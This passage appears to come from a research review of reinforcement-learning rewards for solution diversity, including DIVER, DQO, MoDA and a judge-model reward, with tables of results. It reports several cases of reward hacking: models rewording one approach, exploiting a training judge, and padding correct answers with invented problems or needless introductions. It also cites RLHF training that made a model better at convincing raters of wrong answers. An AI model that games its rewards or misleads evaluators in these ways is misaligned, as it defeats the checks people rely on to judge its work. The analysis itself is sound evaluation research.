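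Lee and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the base model Qwen2.5 for 100 steps. The table shows the number of approaches in 16 correct solutions. GPT-5.2 was the judge except where the heading names Claude.

| Training | 3B, first run | 3B, average of three runs | 3B, first run, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | – | 2.129 | 1.956 |
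| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.791 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.766 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, text | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.756 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 1.712 | 1.573 |

Every kind of training lowered the number of approaches, for both model sizes and with both judges. The differences between the training methods are much less certain. In the first run, models trained with the three diversity rewards scored between 1.519 and 1.884, some above and some below the model given ordinary training. Over three runs, the range for each reward overlaps with that of ordinary training. The lowest score, 1.519, also depends on the judge, since Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same model 1.756. The evidence indicates that these rewards failed to preserve approaches, but not that they made the loss worse. For the 7B model, all three ended below ordinary training, but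 each of those results comes from a single run.

Some of the base model's extra approaches may not be worth keeping. A solution can contain faulty reasoning and still reach the right answer, and the judge might count the faulty reasoning as a separate approach. Training with GRPO also raised the 3B model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 15.2% to 27.8%. Longer training did not bring the approaches back. After 200 steps, the count of approaches was 1.450 with GRPO, 1.587 with DQO and 1.453 with the text version of DIVER.

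### New wording for the same approach

The text version of DIVER kept textual diversity high while the number of approaches fell. To find out where the diversity came from, Lee and colleagues divided all pairs of solutions into those that share an approach and those that do not. Let a be the share of pairs with the same approach, and let d_same and d_diff be the average textual distances in the two groups. Textual diversity is then

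$$T=a\,d_{\text{same}}+(1-a)\,d_{\text{diff}}$$

and the change between two points in training is

$$\Delta T=\bar a\,\Delta d_{\text{same}}+(1-\bar a)\,\Delta d_{\text{diff}}+\Delta a\,(\bar d_{\text{same}}-\bar d_{\text{diff}})$$

where a bar marks the average of the two points. The first term is the gain from solutions that share an approach but drift apart in wording. The second is the same kind of gain for solutions with different approaches. The third reflects the mix of pairs, and it is the term that should grow if a model starts to use more approaches, because fewer pairs then share one.

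The first term accounted for 80.6% of the rise in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100, which leaves only about a fifth for everything else, including any new approaches. This does not show that training singled out solutions with the same approach. If 80% of pairs shared an approach throughout, and rewording added 0.1 to the distance between every pair, the first term would account for 80% of the gain because 80% of the pairs belong to that group.

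The equation version gives clearer evidence, because Lee and colleagues compared groups of four solutions with a fixed mix of approaches. During training, the variety of equations rose sharply in groups where all four solutions shared an approach, but stayed fairly steady in groups split evenly between two approaches. The model had mainly learned from the reward to write different equations for the same method.

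Hu and colleagues argued that DIVER's improvements were not merely superficial. As evidence, they had a judge model compare solutions from several training methods, and it ranked DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. But the judge assessed completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. None of these measures how much solutions differ from one another, so a model could rank higher while using fewer approaches.

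DIVER may still help a model solve more problems. With 32 attempts per problem, Hu and colleagues' model solved 50.0% of the problems in a 2025 competition at least once, 6.7 percentage points more than the next method they name. The competition has only 30 problems, so the lead is two. In Lee and colleagues' three runs, the text version solved 66.5% of olympiad problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 65.1% for ordinary training. Extra variety in wording and calculation could help a model avoid slips even if its strategy never changes.

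### A judge model as the reward

If rewards for varied wording and equations don't capture differences in approach, a natural next step is to reward those differences directly. Lee and colleagues first tested whether using more approaches improves accuracy. They compared sets of 16 solutions that followed either one approach or four, and took the most common answer in each set. With four approaches, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 57.4% for a small Llama model and from 65.2% to 71.6% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2 had supplied these approaches. When GPT-4o mini generated its own, the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 69.8%.

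The model being trained writes eight solutions to a problem, and a judge model, Qwen3.5-35B, groups the correct ones by approach. Each correct solution earns a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the size of its group. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The table shows the bonuses when all eight solutions are correct.

| Groups found by the judge | Bonus for each solution | Total |
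|---|---|---|
| One group of eight | 0.35 | 2.83 |
| Seven and one | 0.38 for the seven, 1.00 for the other | 3.65 |
| Four and four | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Eight groups of one | 1.00 | 8.00 |

The bonus depends only on how the judge groups the solutions. If the judge puts one solution in a group of its own because of an unusual layout, that solution earns 1.00, just as it would for a new approach. GRPO then favours it over the other seven.

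The method can also fail to increase diversity even when the judge makes no mistakes. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so when all the correct ones share an approach, they earn the same bonus and none gains an advantage over the others. The reward can therefore make a rare approach more common only while the model still sometimes uses it.

Lee and colleagues trained the 3B model with this reward and with two variants, 1/n and a smoothed form of 1/√n that allows for the small number of solutions. They then counted approaches with the Qwen judge used in training and with GPT-5.2 as a held-out judge.

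| Training | Training judge (Qwen) | Held-out judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| 1/√n, smoothed | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

With the 1/√n reward, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to the held-out judge. Both judges counted fewer approaches than with ordinary training. The two variants also ended with far fewer approaches than ordinary training according to GPT-5.2, and only slightly more according to Qwen.

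Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the Qwen judge's preferences. The main evidence is that GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen did in the base model's solutions and after GRPO, but fewer after training with any of the three judge rewards. One would expect this if the model had learned to produce differences that only Qwen counts as new approaches.

The evidence that the model exploited its training judge, Qwen, is weaker than the evidence that the reward failed. After training with the 1/√n reward, Qwen's count was 0.23 higher than GPT-5.2's. But Claude's count was 0.24 higher than GPT-5.2's for the text version of DIVER, which had not trained against any judge, so judges' counts can differ by this much even when neither judge was a training target. The reward also did not clearly raise Qwen's count above its count for ordinary training. Lee and colleagues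 do not identify which features of the solutions Qwen wrongly counted as new approaches, so the exploitation remains an inference from the scores.

This test used only the 3B model. The whole study used fairly small models on maths problems, and larger models might respond differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that much stronger models also use fewer strategies than people do as a group. They took 80 competition problems for which people had published 217 distinct strategies online. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 95% to 100% of the problems when asked for one solution. When asked for several different strategies, they gave 184, 152, 151 and 110 valid ones respectively.

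The human strategies came from a community of contributors, while each model had one attempt at listing its own. Together, the four models found 175 of the 217 human strategies and 50 valid ones that were not in the collection. Repeated requests helped each model, but on 20 of the problems even the best model had found only 39 of 55 human strategies after three attempts. Yang and colleagues did not compare the models before and after training, so their results cannot show whether any kind of reward caused these gaps.

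### Correct answers with padding

A reward for correctness can make a diversity score easier to exploit. Chen and colleagues found this when they first trained DQO on school maths problems with a reward for the final answer. The model learned to answer the question and then add unrelated material. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then went on to a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The added question made the response different from the others, while the correct answer still earned the reward.

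Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the question. The model then added material that resembled the question. For example, after correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to five hours, it made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog and solved it. Chen and colleagues finally replaced the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole response, and report that the padding stopped.

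The padding raised the automatic score, but a reader of one of these responses would notice the dog immediately. Rewording and extra equations are harder to detect because each solution still looks normal.

Judge models' explanations of their scores can also count superficial variety as diversity. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare DQO's outputs with those of ordinary training. For short stories, it gave DQO 0.8 out of 1 and ordinary training 0.4. According to its explanation, DQO's stories were mostly about retired people reflecting on their past, and differed mainly in the characters' names and professions. For maths, it cited phrases such as "Let's denote the total number" as signs of variety. A judge model's explanation may not reflect what determined its score, but reasons like these would make a poor training reward.

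People also compared the two models, but only as a check, not to provide a reward. For each of 18 prompts, they saw four responses from each model and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly they thought DQO's set was the more diverse. The average was 0.66, close to the 0.67 from GPT-4o mini, the judge model. Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the scores they print have a correlation of only about 0.41. Both sets favoured DQO overall, but they matched much less closely on individual prompts. The question, as reported, also did not separate ideas from wording, so people may have given credit for either.

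### Safeguards and what they miss

Hu and colleagues built several protections into DIVER. They capped the diversity bonus, reduced its weight during training and gave it only to correct solutions. Restricting the bonus to correct solutions mattered most. When they gave it to all solutions, the responses became extremely long and accuracy on test problems fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the responses from growing but did not restore accuracy.

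Questions without a single right answer need another way to exclude bad responses. MoDA, a method from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), uses a quality gate. For each prompt, a reward model scores five answers from the model as it was before training. These scores set a threshold, and a new answer earns a diversity reward only if its quality score reaches it. The threshold varies between prompts, so answers to a difficult request do not have to meet the same standard as answers to an easy one.

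During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with instructions that range from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The diversity reward for an answer is the embedding distance to its nearest neighbour among the other five. Suppose the six answers form two groups of three, with distance 0 within a group and 1 between the groups. Each answer's average distance to the others is then 0.6, but its nearest neighbour is at distance 0, so its diversity reward is 0. Further penalties discourage excessive length, switching to another language, and mentioning the role in the answer.

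The gate appears to matter. Rewarding only diversity produced the highest diversity scores of any version tested, but accuracy on general tests collapsed when the researchers used the numbered roles. Adding quality and diversity together without a gate gave either little extra diversity or lower accuracy, depending on the weight. With the full method, the model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 before training.

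One exploit remained, this time of the quality reward. A version trained from another model, GLM-4-9B, began its answers with needless introductions such as "As a model...", because the reward model gives long responses higher scores. Removing these introductions raised that version's quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30.

In MoDA's examples, training made the content of the answers more varied, but a pattern remained. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. On a set of open-ended prompts, embedding distance, the kind of measure that training had rewarded, rose from 0.132 to 0.482. The score from a separate classifier, trained to recognise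 whether two answers differ in meaning, rose from 0.400 to 0.472. The two scales are not directly comparable, but an improvement concentrated in the rewarded measure is a reason to check the content separately.

These protections address bad, padded or duplicated answers, but they deal less effectively with good answers that repeat an idea in new words. DIVER already limited its bonus to correct solutions, and the number of approaches still fell. Nearest-neighbour distance would not solve this problem if it relied on the same kind of embeddings, since a paraphrase can be further from the original solution than a different approach is. A held-out judge can expose exploitation, though not prevent it, as long as developers do not then select models by that judge's score.

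In all these methods, a program or a model provided the diversity reward, not people. The nearest parallel with human raters is about correctness. In 2024, Wen and others reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but not at answering correctly. The raters had only three to ten minutes per question, and they accepted wrong answers more often after the training.
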